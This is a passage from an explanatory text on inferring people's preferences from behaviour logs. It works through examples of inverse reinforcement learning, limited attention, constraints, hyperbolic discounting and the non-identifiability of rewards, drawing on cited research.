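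Pan and colleagues conclude that the successful drivers follow reinforcement learning. But a correlation of 0.39 accounts for only about 15 per cent of the variation in the rankings, and some correlation would be expected because the researchers had grouped the drivers by whether their earnings rose, and moving towards profitable choices is one way to raise earnings. The negative correlation is more surprising. It could mean that some drivers learn badly, or that they accepted lower earnings for something the study did not measure, such as shorter trips or a quieter shift.

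### Skill and strength of preference

The commuter at the start of this section took the fast road on 60 mornings out of 100. Under the softmax choice rule, a 60/40 split means that the odds are 1.5 to 1, so

(value of fast road − value of slow road) / noise = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.4

This result fits both a careful person who cares little (a difference in value of 0.4 and noise of 1) and a careless person who cares a great deal (a difference of 4 and noise of 10). Their logs are identical, but they need different help. An app that always chose the fast road would help the careless driver a lot, but it would help the careful driver only a little and would override whatever small reasons they had for the slow trips.

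Changing how carefully the drivers choose would do more to distinguish them than raising the stakes. Suppose the car displayed both travel times before the junction, and this reduced the careless driver's noise to 1. That driver would then take the fast road on 98 per cent of mornings, while the careful driver would stay at 60 per cent. Raising the stakes would affect both drivers equally. If the slow road took 50 minutes longer instead of five, the difference in value would be ten times as large for each of them, and both would take the fast road about 98 per cent of the time.

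Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić (2020), in *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations*, tried to estimate both quantities from behaviour alone. They define an expert as someone whose actions fit that person's own goals, so a person with unusual goals can still be an expert. Their program considers many combinations of reward weights θ and noise β, and updates the probability of each by Bayes' rule:

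P(θ, β | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | θ, β) × P(θ, β)

A low β stands for high expertise. In the commuter example, behaviour could not separate skill from how strongly someone cares. Here it could, because when the researchers compared a fixed list of combinations, they allowed only weights that add up to one. In effect, they assumed that everybody cares equally strongly overall and differs only in what they care about, so consistent behaviour must come from skill. Under this assumption, a skilled person who did not much mind what happened would look like a beginner.

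In simulations, people with known weights steered a robot past obstacles and restricted zones. The program usually found the right broad level of expertise after five journeys, but needed about 15 to estimate the weights well. When it assumed the wrong level of expertise, the policies it inferred were roughly 100 times further from the right ones. The comparison favoured joint estimation, because the wrong level always came from a clearly different group and the correct combination was always on the program's list. When the researchers left the correct combination off the list, the error grew about sixfold.

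They also used records of six real people. Each had marked preferred roads and restricted areas on a plan of a warehouse, then steered a robot across the warehouse once. The table shows three of the six.

| User | Steps taken | Steps on preferred roads | Moves against the marked direction | Estimated noise | Estimated weights: short path, restricted areas, roads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 02 | 130 | 110 | 15 | 0.30 | 0.40, 0.40, 0.20 |
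| 06 | 162 | 70 | 23 | 0.30 | 0.50, 0.50, 0 |
| 07 | 132 | 98 | 15 | 0.87 | 0.67, 0.06, 0.27 |

Users 02 and 07 performed almost equally well, yet the program rated 07 as much less skilled. Carreno-Medrano and colleagues found that 07's single journey could be explained by either a skilled user who did not care about the roads or an unskilled user who did not care about the restricted areas. The figures in the table are averages over such possibilities, so they may not match either explanation.

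User 06 shows that an estimate can look clear and still be unreliable. The program estimated that this user was fairly skilled and gave no importance to the preferred roads, although the user had drawn those roads. The best journey the researchers calculated from the estimated weights included 37 moves against the marked directions, more than the user had made. Perhaps the user didn't mind such moves, or perhaps the user steered badly and wanted the robot to do better. One journey is not enough to tell which, and the researchers had no independent record of what the users wanted beyond the plans the users drew.

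### Learning from ranked drivers

The analyst does not have to infer people's relative skill from the log if another source already ranks them. Castro, Li and Zhang use such a ranking in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Ranked Experts* (2019). They argue that the behaviour of poor performers is useful because experts' behaviour reveals little about the options they avoid.

Their method describes each driver by average feature counts μ, such as the share of time spent in each place. It then looks for weights w that put the drivers in the right order:

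w · μ(better driver) > w · μ(worse driver)

Among the weights that do this, it chooses those that leave the widest gaps between the ranks. It also allows some drivers to be out of order, but with a penalty.

Suppose a top-ranked taxi spends 40 per cent of its empty time near hospitals and none in the hills, while a low-ranked taxi spends 10 per cent near hospitals and 30 per cent in the hills. With a weight of +1 for hospitals and −1 for hills, the top-ranked taxi scores 0.4 and the low-ranked taxi scores −0.2. From the top-ranked taxi's log alone, the hills would look like any other place it never visits.

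Castro and colleagues first tested their method on a simulated grid in which even rows were better than odd ones, but the best route did not reveal this. Their method detected the difference, and the resulting behaviour scored at least 20 per cent better than the behaviour produced by Abbeel and Ng's method, which learns only from the expert. However, Castro and colleagues had designed the lower-ranked behaviour to differ in its use of odd and even rows, which provided the information their method needed.

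They then turned to a year of GPS data from 5,000 taxis in Hangzhou. They ranked drivers by how little time they spent without a passenger, and took ten taxis from each of three ranks. The method gave high values to the airport, bus stations and hospitals and low values to the mountains, which seems sensible. But they judged the result only by inspecting the map, and did not test whether following it would help drivers find passengers sooner. Castro wrote the paper in 2011, but a conference rejected it. Castro published it unrevised in 2019, and by then no longer had the code or data.

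For ordinary drivers, the main obstacle is ranking them. Time without a passenger is a reasonable score for a taxi driver, but nobody has an equivalent score for a commuter whose goals are unknown. If an analyst ranked commuters by speed, the method would treat people who enjoy scenic roads as bad drivers and learn to avoid those roads. Even with taxi drivers, Castro and colleagues had trouble when they tried to learn good routes rather than good places to find passengers. Their method often ranked drivers incorrectly, and they had to remove the worst cases.

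### Treating the person as a learner

A newcomer's first trips can contain information that an expert's trips lack, because they show how the person reacts to each new experience. A program that expects settled habits treats these first trips as noise. In *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, Giles and Chan (2020) give an example with two buttons, each equally likely to deliver an apple or a banana. Someone who knows these odds has no reason to prefer one button, so an observer who sees only the button presses learns nothing about the person's taste in fruit.

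Now suppose that the person doesn't know how the buttons work, and the first press of the left button delivers an apple. Assume that a liked fruit counts as +1, a disliked one as −1 and an untried button as 0, with noise of 1. A person who likes apples will then press the left button again with a probability of 73 per cent, and a person who dislikes them with a probability of 27 per cent. A second press on the left is therefore evidence for liking apples, by 2.7 to 1. The behaviour is more informative because the person mistakenly believes that the button matters.

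To use this kind of evidence, Giles and Chan let the person's policy depend on earlier trips:

P(reward function | trips) ∝ P(reward function) × ∏ P(tripₙ | reward function, experience before trip n)

For each possible reward function, the program replays the log. It calculates how rewarding each trip would have been, updates the expectations the person would have had, and checks how well those expectations predict the next trip.

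This can even resolve the ambiguity of reward shaping, in which different reward functions produce the same settled behaviour. In the earlier toll example, the two halves of the road could score −4 and −2, or 0 and −6. Suppose a newcomer expects every untried road to score 0 and has driven the whole toll road once. Back at the midpoint, the driver chooses between an untried exit and the second half of the toll road. With noise of 1, the probability of trying the exit is 88 per cent if the second half scored −2 and 99.8 per cent if it scored −6. This difference disappears once the driver knows all the exits, because shaping changes all their scores by the same amount.

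Giles and Chan compared simulated experts and learners using four reward functions that produced identical expert behaviour. The expert's choices gave no evidence about which function was correct, but when the learner chose fairly consistently, the program identified the correct one with near certainty within 500 trips. In a small grid world with 25 possible reward functions, learners were more informative than experts when both chose noisily, but less informative when both chose consistently.

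The program started with a probability of 4 per cent for each of the 25 reward functions. When it treated a learner as someone with settled habits, its probability for the correct function was barely higher after 181 trips. It did about as badly when it treated a settled person as a learner. It usually did much better when it correctly assumed learning but had the details wrong. The earliest trips misled the program most when its assumption was wrong, so an analyst who assumes settled habits might do well to leave out the first weeks after someone moves house.

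All of these people were simulated, and they learned by rules from the same family that the program assumed. An analyst studying a real driver would also have to guess what the driver expected at the start and how each trip felt, because a log may record that a trip took 40 minutes but not whether the driver found it unpleasant.

### When large numbers help

Some errors cancel out in a large log. Suppose 101 people choose between two roads, one of which is better for all of them, and each independently has a 60 per cent chance of picking the better one. On average, 60.6 people pick it, with a standard deviation of about 4.9. A majority needs only 51 people, so the majority picks the better road about 98 per cent of the time.

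Both conditions are necessary. If an out-of-date sign lowers everyone's probability of choosing correctly to 0.4, the majority is right only 2 per cent of the time, and adding more people lowers that figure further. Shared biases and false beliefs have the same effect. If 60 of the people want to arrive early and 41 want a quiet drive, no single road is better for everyone. The majority's choice then shows what the larger group wants, and an app that recommended it to everyone would be wrong for the other 41.

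Chess is useful for studying both kinds of error because websites store millions of games by players of known strength, the players mostly share the goal of winning, and computers can judge the quality of each move. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues, 2020) describes nine versions of a program called Maia, each trained on games between players of similar strength. The versions correctly predicted about half of human moves, and each did best on players close to the level it was trained on. Stockfish, a conventional chess program, matched at most about 40 per cent, even when the researchers limited how far ahead it could look. Weaker players' mistakes therefore have a pattern, which a model of good play with random errors added would miss.

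But players' errors differ enough for averaging to help. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a model to imitate chess games by players rated up to 1000. When they made it choose the most probable move almost every time, it played at about 1500, because a blunder that only a few players make in a given position is rarely the most probable move. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them, which the researchers attribute to less variety in the data.

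Nearly all the players were trying to win, so the model did not have to infer their goals. A similar model trained on commuters' trips would also produce the most popular choice at each junction, and it might avoid many of the wrong turns that individual commuters make. But judging whether its routes were better would require a way to score a commute as reliably as a chess program scores a move, and the score would have to reflect what each commuter wants.

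## What if people did not know their alternatives or could not take them?

Suppose the person in Steinhardt and Evans's example of the closed café arrives at six in the evening, after closing time. The phone logs the walk but not what the person expected to find, so a model that assumes people are fully informed will infer that this person likes walks.

To avoid this, the analyst has to estimate the person's goal and belief together. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) gives a general formula. If the belief doesn't change on the way, and people with different goals are equally well informed, it simplifies to

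P(goal, belief | actions) ∝ P(goal) × P(belief) × ∏ₜ P(actionₜ | goal, belief)

Suppose 80 per cent of the people who might set out at this hour want a drink and 20 per cent want a walk, and half of each group think the café is open.

| Goal | Belief | Share of people | Chance of walking to the café | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A drink | The café is open | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| A drink | The café is closed | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
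| A walk | The café is open | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| A walk | The café is closed | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.03 |

The two rows for a drink add up to 0.38 out of 0.44, so the probability that the person wanted a drink is 86 per cent. A model that assumes full knowledge uses only the two rows in which the person thinks the café is closed. In those rows, a drink accounts for 0.02 out of 0.05, so the model puts the probability at 40 per cent.

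Later trips help because the person now knows the opening hours. If the same person walks to the café at six the next evening, the probability that they want a drink falls from 86 to 51 per cent, and to 15 per cent after a third evening. But many records don't show what a person did after learning more. Steinhardt and Evans mention someone who takes a drug widely known to be ineffective. The person may wrongly believe that the drug works, have picked up the wrong pill, or want the side effects.

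Beliefs also affect how strong a preference appears to be. A person who is unsure about the opening hours weighs the drink by the chance of getting it:

value of going = believed chance that the café is open × value of the drink − cost of the walk

If the walk reduces the gain by 2 units, someone who values the drink at 10 and is 90 per cent sure that the café is open expects to gain 7. Someone who values it at 20 and is 45 per cent sure also expects to gain 7. They will behave identically until someone tells them that the café is definitely open, which raises the expected gain by 1 unit for the first person and 11 for the second.

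In the economists' models that Rawat and Rust describe, the person usually sees things that the analyst does not. In the café example, however, the analyst knows the opening hours and the person doesn't.

### A toll road that some drivers have never heard of

In the earlier toll example, drivers split evenly between a 20-minute road with a $2 toll and a 30-minute free road, which implied that they valued their time at $12 an hour. Now suppose that there are 300 drivers and 100 of them take the free road because they do not know that the toll road exists. The 150 drivers who pay the toll are all among the other 200, so 75 per cent of the informed drivers choose the toll road.

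Odds of 3 to 1 mean that its reward is higher by ln 3, or about 1.1 units. If a minute still costs 0.2 units and a dollar costs c units, then

(−0.2 × 20 − 2c) − (−0.2 × 30) = 1.1

which gives c = 0.45. A minute is therefore worth 0.2/0.45 dollars, or 44 cents, which comes to about $27 an hour. The log has not changed, but the estimate has more than doubled. The table repeats the calculation for other levels of awareness.

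| Drivers who don't know the toll road | Informed drivers who take it | Cost of a dollar, in units | Value of time per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 1.00 | $12 |
| 10% | 56% | 0.89 | $14 |
| 20% | 63% | 0.74 | $16 |
| 33% | 75% | 0.45 | $27 |
| 40% | 83% | 0.20 | $61 |
| 45% | 91% | −0.15 | None, since drivers would enjoy paying |

The inferred dislike of paying a dollar falls to zero when about 43 per cent of drivers are unaware. An analyst who is sure that people dislike paying can rule out a higher share, but the log is still compatible with every value of time from $12 upwards.

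The two models also give different forecasts. If the toll fell to $1, the original model predicts that 73 per cent of drivers would pay it, while the model in which a third of drivers are unaware of the toll road predicts only 55 per cent. An advertising campaign would have no effect in the original model, but in the second it could raise the toll road's share from 50 to 75 per cent at the current toll.

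The 75 per cent figure also depends on informed and uninformed drivers having the same tastes. People who hate delays probably look harder for faster roads, so the $27 may apply only to drivers who already know about this road.

### Wrong ideas about how things work

People can know all their options and still be wrong about what those options do. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, tried to recover such mistakes from behaviour. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) takes the real effects of each action as given and looks for the reward. Reddy and colleagues first watch people do tasks with a known reward, and look for the beliefs that would make their actions sensible. With later rewards counted in full, the value of an action is

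value(s, a) = Σ P_believed(s′ | s, a) × [r(s, a, s′) + V(s′)]

where the sum covers every state s′ that the person thinks might follow. Once the program has estimated the believed probabilities, it keeps them fixed and infers what the person wants in new tasks.

Several sets of beliefs usually fit the same actions. If the data cover only one task, any behaviour fits the assumption that the person expects every action to lead straight to the target. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several tasks with different targets. In some tests they also assume that the outcome a person expects from an action is one that some available action could really produce.

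The first experiment simulated people moving around a grid of 49 squares, using buttons that did not do what they expected. For instance, the "left" button might move them down. The program's estimates of their beliefs improved as it saw more tasks, and were better when the buttons were mixed up in the same way everywhere on the grid. Standard IRL could not learn these people's rewards on its own, but it succeeded when it used the estimated beliefs. A program that tried to learn rewards and beliefs at the same time did better than chance, but much worse than learning the beliefs first and then the rewards.

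Twelve real people then played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. They often crashed, as if they underestimated gravity. The program calculated that their actions would have been closer to optimal in a slower version of the game. It used this version to estimate where each player was trying to go next, then chose the action that would take the spacecraft there in the real game. With this help, players landed more often and crashed less. Their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

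This is good evidence that the help worked, but weaker evidence that the program had found the players' beliefs, because nobody knows what they believed about the game's physics. The assistance also reduced the craft's average speed by 30 per cent, which might have helped players with slow reactions even if they understood gravity perfectly.

The main obstacle to using everyday logs is that the rewards must be known. Trips from a courier firm that pays only for speed might be suitable, because a courier who keeps taking a slow road probably believes it is fast. But we don't know what a family wants from its weekend trips. Reddy and colleagues note that their method can in principle work with unknown rewards, but that the beliefs are then usually too difficult to learn.

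### Which mistakes about the options are harmless

In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) studied what happens when a robot is wrong about which options a person was choosing between. In their example, a shop sells two packs of peanuts, and a shopper notices only the expensive one because of its flashy packaging, and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both packs will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

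Under the softmax choice rule, the probability of a choice depends on a sum over all the options. The sum should cover the options the person really had, but the robot uses the options it assumes they had. Sometimes the mistake is obvious, as when a log shows a car on a road that the model treats as impassable. Freedman and colleagues studied cases where the recorded choice is among both the real options and the assumed ones, so nothing looks wrong.

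They simulated people crossing four small grids that contained lava, with 24 trials for each kind of error. They measured how much reward the robot lost by using the wrong list instead of the right one. A negative loss means the error helped, for example by making the robot more confident in the true reward.

| Options on the robot's list | Where the best option is | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Only some of those the person had | On both lists | 0.04 |
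| All those the person had, and extra ones | On both lists | −0.04 |
| Some missing and some extra | On both lists | −0.001 |
| All those the person had, and extra ones | Only on the robot's list | 0.23 |
| Some missing and some extra | Only on the robot's list | 2.06 |

The first two losses cancel exactly, and Freedman and colleagues prove that this must happen whenever a driver would take the same road from a short list as from a long one. If the robot loses something by assuming the short list when the long one is correct, it gains the same amount by assuming the long list when the short one is correct. The average loss is therefore zero when both situations are equally common. A single error can still do harm, and an analyst who always makes the same mistake cannot count on the two cancelling.

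The last row includes the worst possible error, which is to infer the opposite of what a person prefers. Suppose a driver knows only two roads, one that takes 40 minutes with a $3 toll and one that takes 50 minutes with a $4 toll, and picks the first because it is faster and cheaper. The analyst's list contains that road, a 20-minute free road and a 30-minute road with a $1 toll, but not the 50-minute one. The driver then appears to have chosen the slowest and most expensive road available, so the analyst will infer that the driver likes delays and tolls.

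Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large choice set because this makes the worst case less likely. Adding the 50-minute road to the list would at least show that the driver avoided something worse. But a long list can also hide what people want. The $12 estimate above came from a list that was too large because it included the toll road for everyone. The simulations also drew most choice sets at random, while real drivers tend to overlook particular kinds of road, such as those without signs.

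### Separating attention from taste

Economists and marketing researchers call the options that someone actually weighs up a consideration set. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl (2021), in *What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?*, trace the usual model to a 1977 paper by Charles Manski, which splits a choice into two steps:

P(choose j) = Σ P(consider set C) × P(choose j from C)

The sum covers every set C that contains option j. In the toll example, two thirds of drivers consider both roads and 75 per cent of those choose the toll road, which gives the 50 per cent in the log.

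*A Random Attention Model* (2017) points out that, without further assumptions, limited attention alone can explain any choice, because the person may have noticed only the option they took. If half of the drivers know only the toll road and the other half know only the free one, the log contains no information about their tastes. Accurate predictions do not show that a two-step model has identified people's tastes, since *Consider or Choose?* (2023) finds that consideration sets alone can account for the strong predictive performance of such models.

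Abaluck and Adams-Prassl look for signs of inattention in how people respond to changes in their options. Suppose that drivers have a usual road and an equally good alternative, but only 40 per cent of them ever compare the two. Half of those who compare take the alternative, so 20 per cent of all drivers use it. If the alternative becomes five minutes faster, 73 per cent of those who compare will take it, and its share of all drivers will rise to 29 per cent.

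Now suppose that the usual road becomes five minutes slower instead. For a driver who always compares the roads, this is the same change, and the alternative's share should again be 29 per cent. But a delay on the usual road may also lead more people to look for another. If 60 per cent now compare the roads, up from 40 per cent, the alternative's share rises to 44 per cent. That is about one and a half times 29 per cent, so a researcher could infer from the two shares that the proportion of drivers who compare the roads has grown by about half.

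They do not yet show that it grew from 40 to 60 per cent rather than, say, from 20 to 30. To find the level, Abaluck and Adams-Prassl assume either that everyone starts comparing once the usual option becomes bad enough, or that attention follows a particular curve. Their method also needs several other conditions:

- People who compare the options care only about differences in price, so a rise that is equal for every option changes nothing.
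- The data show how choices respond when the price of each option changes separately.
- Unrecorded influences on attention are unrelated to unrecorded influences on taste.
- At least some features of one option have no effect on whether people notice another.

This test also works only if people's attention depends on the features that change. If the same third of drivers are unaware of the toll road whatever the tolls and travel times, the two responses will match and the test will not detect the problem. A large toll cut could still reveal it, because the toll road could never attract more than two thirds of the drivers.

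To check the method, Abaluck and Adams-Prassl had 149 Yale students make 50 choices each from random selections drawn from ten products. More expensive products appeared more often. A standard model that assumed the students saw all ten products estimated the effect of a dollar on a product's appeal at −0.054. Estimating it with the true selections gave −0.173. The new method, using only the choices, gave −0.196 or −0.157, depending on how the researchers fitted it. The test favoured the new method in one respect, because the researchers had generated the selections with the same kind of attention model they fitted.

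They also studied 79,286 older Americans who had drug insurance under Medicare, of whom 93.7 per cent kept their plan from the year before. Decisions to switch were almost three times as sensitive to the premium of a person's own plan as to the premiums of other plans. If people had paid full attention to the alternatives, the low rate of switching would imply that they valued avoiding a switch at $1,224. The model with limited attention put the cost of switching at $287 and estimated that only 15 per cent of people considered another plan.

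The two models give different predictions for a proposal to move people automatically into the cheapest plan and let them switch back. The first predicts that everyone would return to their old plan, and the second that 96 per cent would stay in the new one. No government had tried the policy when the study appeared, so the predictions were untested.

An analyst can also accept a range of answers. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari, 2020) observes that researchers often make assumptions about choice sets to get a single answer, not because the data support them. *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues, 2019) assumes only that each person considered some minimum number of options. If a driver considered at least four of five roads, the chosen road must be one of the driver's two favourites. If the minimum is two, the choice shows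 only that the road is not the driver's least favourite.

Barseghyan and colleagues applied this to households choosing a car insurance deductible, the amount they pay themselves after an accident. Some earlier studies had found implausibly strong risk aversion. Barseghyan and colleagues could explain the choices with low risk aversion, but only if more than three in four households chose from just some of the deductibles on offer.

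### Constraints that look like preferences

Some of those households may have known about every deductible but been unable to afford the higher premium or the larger bill after an accident. The same problem arises when a phone log shows someone staying at home. Suppose a parent stays in on 95 evenings out of 100. If the parent was free to go out every night, the odds are 19 to 1 in favour of staying in, which appears to be better by ln 19, or 2.9 units. But if the parent had childcare on only six of the 100 evenings and went out on five of them, the odds are 5 to 1 in favour of going out, which now appears to be better by ln 5, or 1.6 units.

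An app that treated staying home as the parent's preference would suggest films to watch there, although the parent would probably prefer a babysitter. Logging more evenings at home would only make the false preference look more certain.

Constraints are often hard to distinguish from preferences. Suppose a parent must pay a babysitter $60 to go out for the evening. If the parent has the money, the analyst could include going out in the choice set and add $60 to its cost, and staying home to save the money would count as a choice. A parent with no money left that month does not have the option of going out.

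Past choices can create constraints too. A person without a car cannot drive to a distant beach. Some people have no car because they can't afford one, and others because they never wanted to go far. In the second group, not having a car is evidence about preferences, so an analyst cannot assume that what people can do is unrelated to what they like. Barseghyan and colleagues' method allows for this connection, but many other methods rule it out.

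Constraints can also vary from day to day. Barseghyan and colleagues mention commuters who temporarily lose one of their usual ways to travel. If someone else uses a shared car on Tuesdays, a log of bus trips could suggest that the commuter prefers the bus that day. Tran and colleagues recommend stating the feasible actions explicitly, which for the shared car would require knowing the movements of everyone in the household.

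### Searches, map views and messages

A few additional records could resolve many of these cases. If the café visitor had searched for the opening hours before leaving, the analyst would have good reason to think that the person knew them. A search for "cafés open now" outside the locked door would suggest that the person still wanted a drink. A calendar or a survey could show when a parent had childcare. For the toll road, a navigation app could store which routes it displayed, with their times and prices. (An app that hides some routes also affects what its users learn to want, which is a separate problem.)

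A driver may not have considered every route shown on the screen. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl advise treating search rankings and eye-tracking data as clues to attention rather than direct measurements of it. A driver may glance at the toll road without taking in its price, or may know the road so well that they don't need to look.

Following the same people for longer can help if their options stay the same. *Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Choice Sets* (2019) shows how to estimate preferences and choice sets together from panel data under such conditions, even when the two are related. Friends' choices can also help. In *Peer Effects in Random Consideration Sets* (2019), they affect which options a person considers, and changes in them help to separate attention from preference. If a driver first uses the toll road the week after a colleague does, the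 colleague may have mentioned it, or both may have reacted to the same roadworks.

The most direct approach is to change what people know. *Random Utility and Limited Consideration* (2018) reports an experiment that varied how hard it was to consider the options. This changed which options people considered, but the researchers could not reject the hypothesis that preferences stayed the same. If that holds for drivers, a city could send a message about the toll road to a random half of them. Suppose the toll road's share rises to 75 per cent among those who receive it and stays at 50 per cent among the rest. Two thirds of drivers must then have known about the road without the message, because 50 is two thirds of 75, and the value of time is $27 an hour.

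This works only if the message informs everyone who receives it and doesn't persuade them in other ways. If 60 per cent of the previously unaware drivers read it, the share among those who receive it rises to 65 per cent instead of 75. An analyst who assumed that everyone had read the message would conclude that 77 per cent of drivers already knew the road and that their time was worth about $17 an hour. Asking drivers afterwards whether they know the toll road would reveal the mistake.

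## Can biases and habits be separated from preferences?

Someone who knows every option and is free to take any of them may still act against their own wishes, and do so in the same way each time. Procrastination is a familiar case. Suppose that a tedious task costs a person 1 unit on the day they do it and pays 2.5 units a day later, and that they have nine days to finish it. Suppose also that the person divides the value of anything d days away by 1 + d. On the first day, the options compare like this:

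work today = −1 + 2.5/2 = 0.25

work tomorrow = −1/2 + 2.5/3 ≈ 0.33

Working tomorrow looks better, so the person waits. The comparison has the same result every day until the deadline. The person then does the task, because working is worth 0.25 and losing the reward is worth 0.

An observer who assumes full rationality will misread the first eight days. When finishing early has even a slight advantage, a rational person will do the task at once if the reward outweighs the effort, and otherwise will never do it. So when the person waits, the observer concludes that the reward is worth less than 1 unit to them.

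Ordinary impatience does not explain why a person puts off a task and then does it. The usual discount factor multiplies value by the same number, say 0.9, for each day of delay. Working tomorrow is then worth 0.9 times as much as working today, so anyone who finds the task worth doing does it today. To wait and then work, a person has to discount steeply over the first day and more gently after that, which psychologists call hyperbolic discounting.

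Its strength varies between people. If value falls by a factor of 1 + kd and the reward is R, the nine days contain two pieces of evidence:

the person worked on the last day: −1 + R/(1 + k) > 0, so R > 1 + k

the person waited until then: −1/(1 + k) + R/(1 + 2k) > −1 + R/(1 + k), so R < 1 + 2k

| Strength of discounting, k | Rewards that fit the log |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 to 1.2 |
| 1 | 2 to 3 |
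| 4 | 5 to 9 |

Any reward above 1 fits the log with a suitable k, which is the opposite of what the rational observer concluded. The person's choices in other areas of life could narrow the range. For example, someone who takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow has a k above 0.1, provided they discount money and work in the same way.

### Nine days in a simulation

Steinhardt and Evans simulated an observer who watches a procrastinator called Alice for nine days and tries to infer how much she values finishing a task. They compared two models. One assumes that Alice chooses optimally apart from an unknown amount of softmax noise. The other also allows for hyperbolic discounting of unknown strength.

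After six days of waiting, the first model assigns a very high probability to Alice not caring about the task. An assistant that relied on this estimate might stop reminding her three days before the deadline. When Alice does the work on the last day, the estimate jumps back to roughly where it started, because the model can fit the whole sequence only if she chooses very erratically. The second model never assigns a high probability to her not caring. Steinhardt and Evans note that a longer deadline would widen the gap between the two models.

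The second model did better because it included the right kind of bias, but it too would have failed on a different kind of lapse. Steinhardt and Evans also describe a person who keeps forgetting their login passwords and resetting them. A program that infers goals from key presses might conclude that this person wants to reset passwords. Discounting does not explain this behaviour, and models of limited information, like the one for the closed café, fit it poorly because people forget some strings of characters and remember others.

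### Temptation and foresight

A fuller model of this kind comes from Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*. Their imaginary people follow the softmax choice rule, may have false beliefs, and may discount hyperbolically. In simplified form, the value of an action d steps from now is

value(a, d) = reward(a)/(1 + kd) + expected value of the next action, at delay d + 1

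People who discount in this way differ in how well they predict their own choices. A naive person expects to weigh later choices as they weigh them today, while a sophisticated person knows that each choice will look different when it is close. The procrastinator above is naive because they expect to work tomorrow. A sophisticated person with the same tastes would finish on one of the first three days. They would rather work today, which is worth 0.25 to them, than in four days, which is worth 0.22, so they start as soon as they foresee a delay that long.

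Evans and colleagues' main example is a walk to lunch. A vegetarian café lies beyond a doughnut shop, and a second branch of the shop is slightly closer to the start, in another direction. Suppose a doughnut is worth 3 on arrival, a café meal is worth 7 one minute after arrival, and k is 1 per minute.

| Option | Value at the start | Value at the door of the shop on the way |
|---|---|---|
| Doughnut at the nearer branch, 4 minutes away | 0.60 | – |
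| Doughnut at the branch on the way, 5 minutes | 0.50 | 3.00 |
| Café by the short route, 7 minutes | 0.78 | 1.75 |
| Café by a longer route that avoids the shop, 9 minutes | 0.64 | – |

A naive walker sets off for the café by the short route, reaches the doughnut shop and goes in. A sophisticated walker expects to be tempted and takes the longer route to avoid the shop.

An observer can work backwards from the trip to the walker's preferences. If the walker is naive, chooses without noise and values a doughnut at 3, then the café must be worth more than 5.4, or the walker would have gone to the nearer doughnut shop. It must also be worth less than 12, or the walker would have resisted the doughnut. So a trip that ended with a doughnut is evidence that the walker values the café more than the doughnut. But the walker may instead choose very noisily, or may not have known about the nearer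 branch. A walker who takes the longer route may also have been heading for a noodle shop on it that turned out to be closed. Evans and colleagues' program assigns a probability to each combination of tastes, beliefs, discounting and noise.

They compared the program's conclusions with people's judgements in three experiments. In the first, 120 participants knew that the walker was well informed and had already seen two trips that suggested a liking for the café. They rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of the short route, and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of the long one. In the second, 71 participants wrote their own explanations without this background, and mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation. The program's three leading explanations for each route were the same as the participants'.

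In the third experiment, 50 participants saw the walker choose doughnuts twice and take the longer route to the café once. The program gave a probability of 59 per cent that the walker preferred the café, and 54 per cent of the participants thought so too. The participants' figure has a margin of error of seven points, so they may have been evenly split. A model that did not account for temptation inferred that the walker preferred doughnuts.

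Agreement with human judges is also a limited test. The walkers were invented, so nobody could check what they wanted, and the program and the participants could make the same mistake. Evans and colleagues themselves call for a different standard. Still, the participants did not assume that people value most what they choose most often.

### One log, many explanations

Evans and colleagues gave their program a short list of possible biases. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam’s razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what behaviour reveals without such a list. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which is whatever turns the person's wishes into a policy:

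p(R) = policy

The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and habits. The observer sees only the policy and has to work out both the planner p and the reward function R.

Mindermann and Armstrong prove that every reward function is compatible with every policy (a person's pattern of behaviour) if nothing is assumed about the planner, the process that turns preferences into actions. For any reward function, one can choose a planner that produces the observed policy regardless of what the person wants. More data would not help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows the policy perfectly.

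A driver takes a 25-minute road to work every morning, although another road takes 20 minutes. The first four rows of the table use planners from Mindermann and Armstrong's argument, and the last row gives what a friend of the driver might say.

| How the driver chooses | What the driver wants | What a helpful app would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the best road (rational) | The slow road, perhaps for its view | The slow road |
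| Picks the worst road (anti-rational) | To avoid the slow road | The fast road |
| Takes this road whatever they want (indifferent) | Nothing | Either road |
| Picks the best next turn and never looks ahead (greedy) | To make exactly the turns in the log | The slow road |
| Follows an old habit, but otherwise chooses sensibly | To arrive sooner | The fast road |

The indifferent driver acts purely out of habit. The anti-rational driver behaves exactly like the rational one because the two reversals cancel.

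This ambiguity is worse than the ones in fitting a reward function to rational behaviour. An unknown scale does not change which option is best, and observing the same people in different environments can reduce the ambiguity from reward shaping. Here, observing more environments does not help, because a planner can be chosen to match whatever the person does in all of them.

Suppose that roadworks close the slow road for a month, and the driver stays on the fast road after the slow one reopens. Most people would say that taking the slow road had been a habit. They would be assuming, reasonably but without evidence from the log, that the driver's tastes stayed the same and that the later choice was better considered.

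The ambiguity can also lead a helper to choose badly. Mindermann and Armstrong apply an earlier result to show that, whatever a helper does, its loss is at least half of the largest possible loss under some reward function that fits the person's behaviour. For instance, an app choosing between two roads could toss a coin, but it would still choose the wrong road half of the time.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

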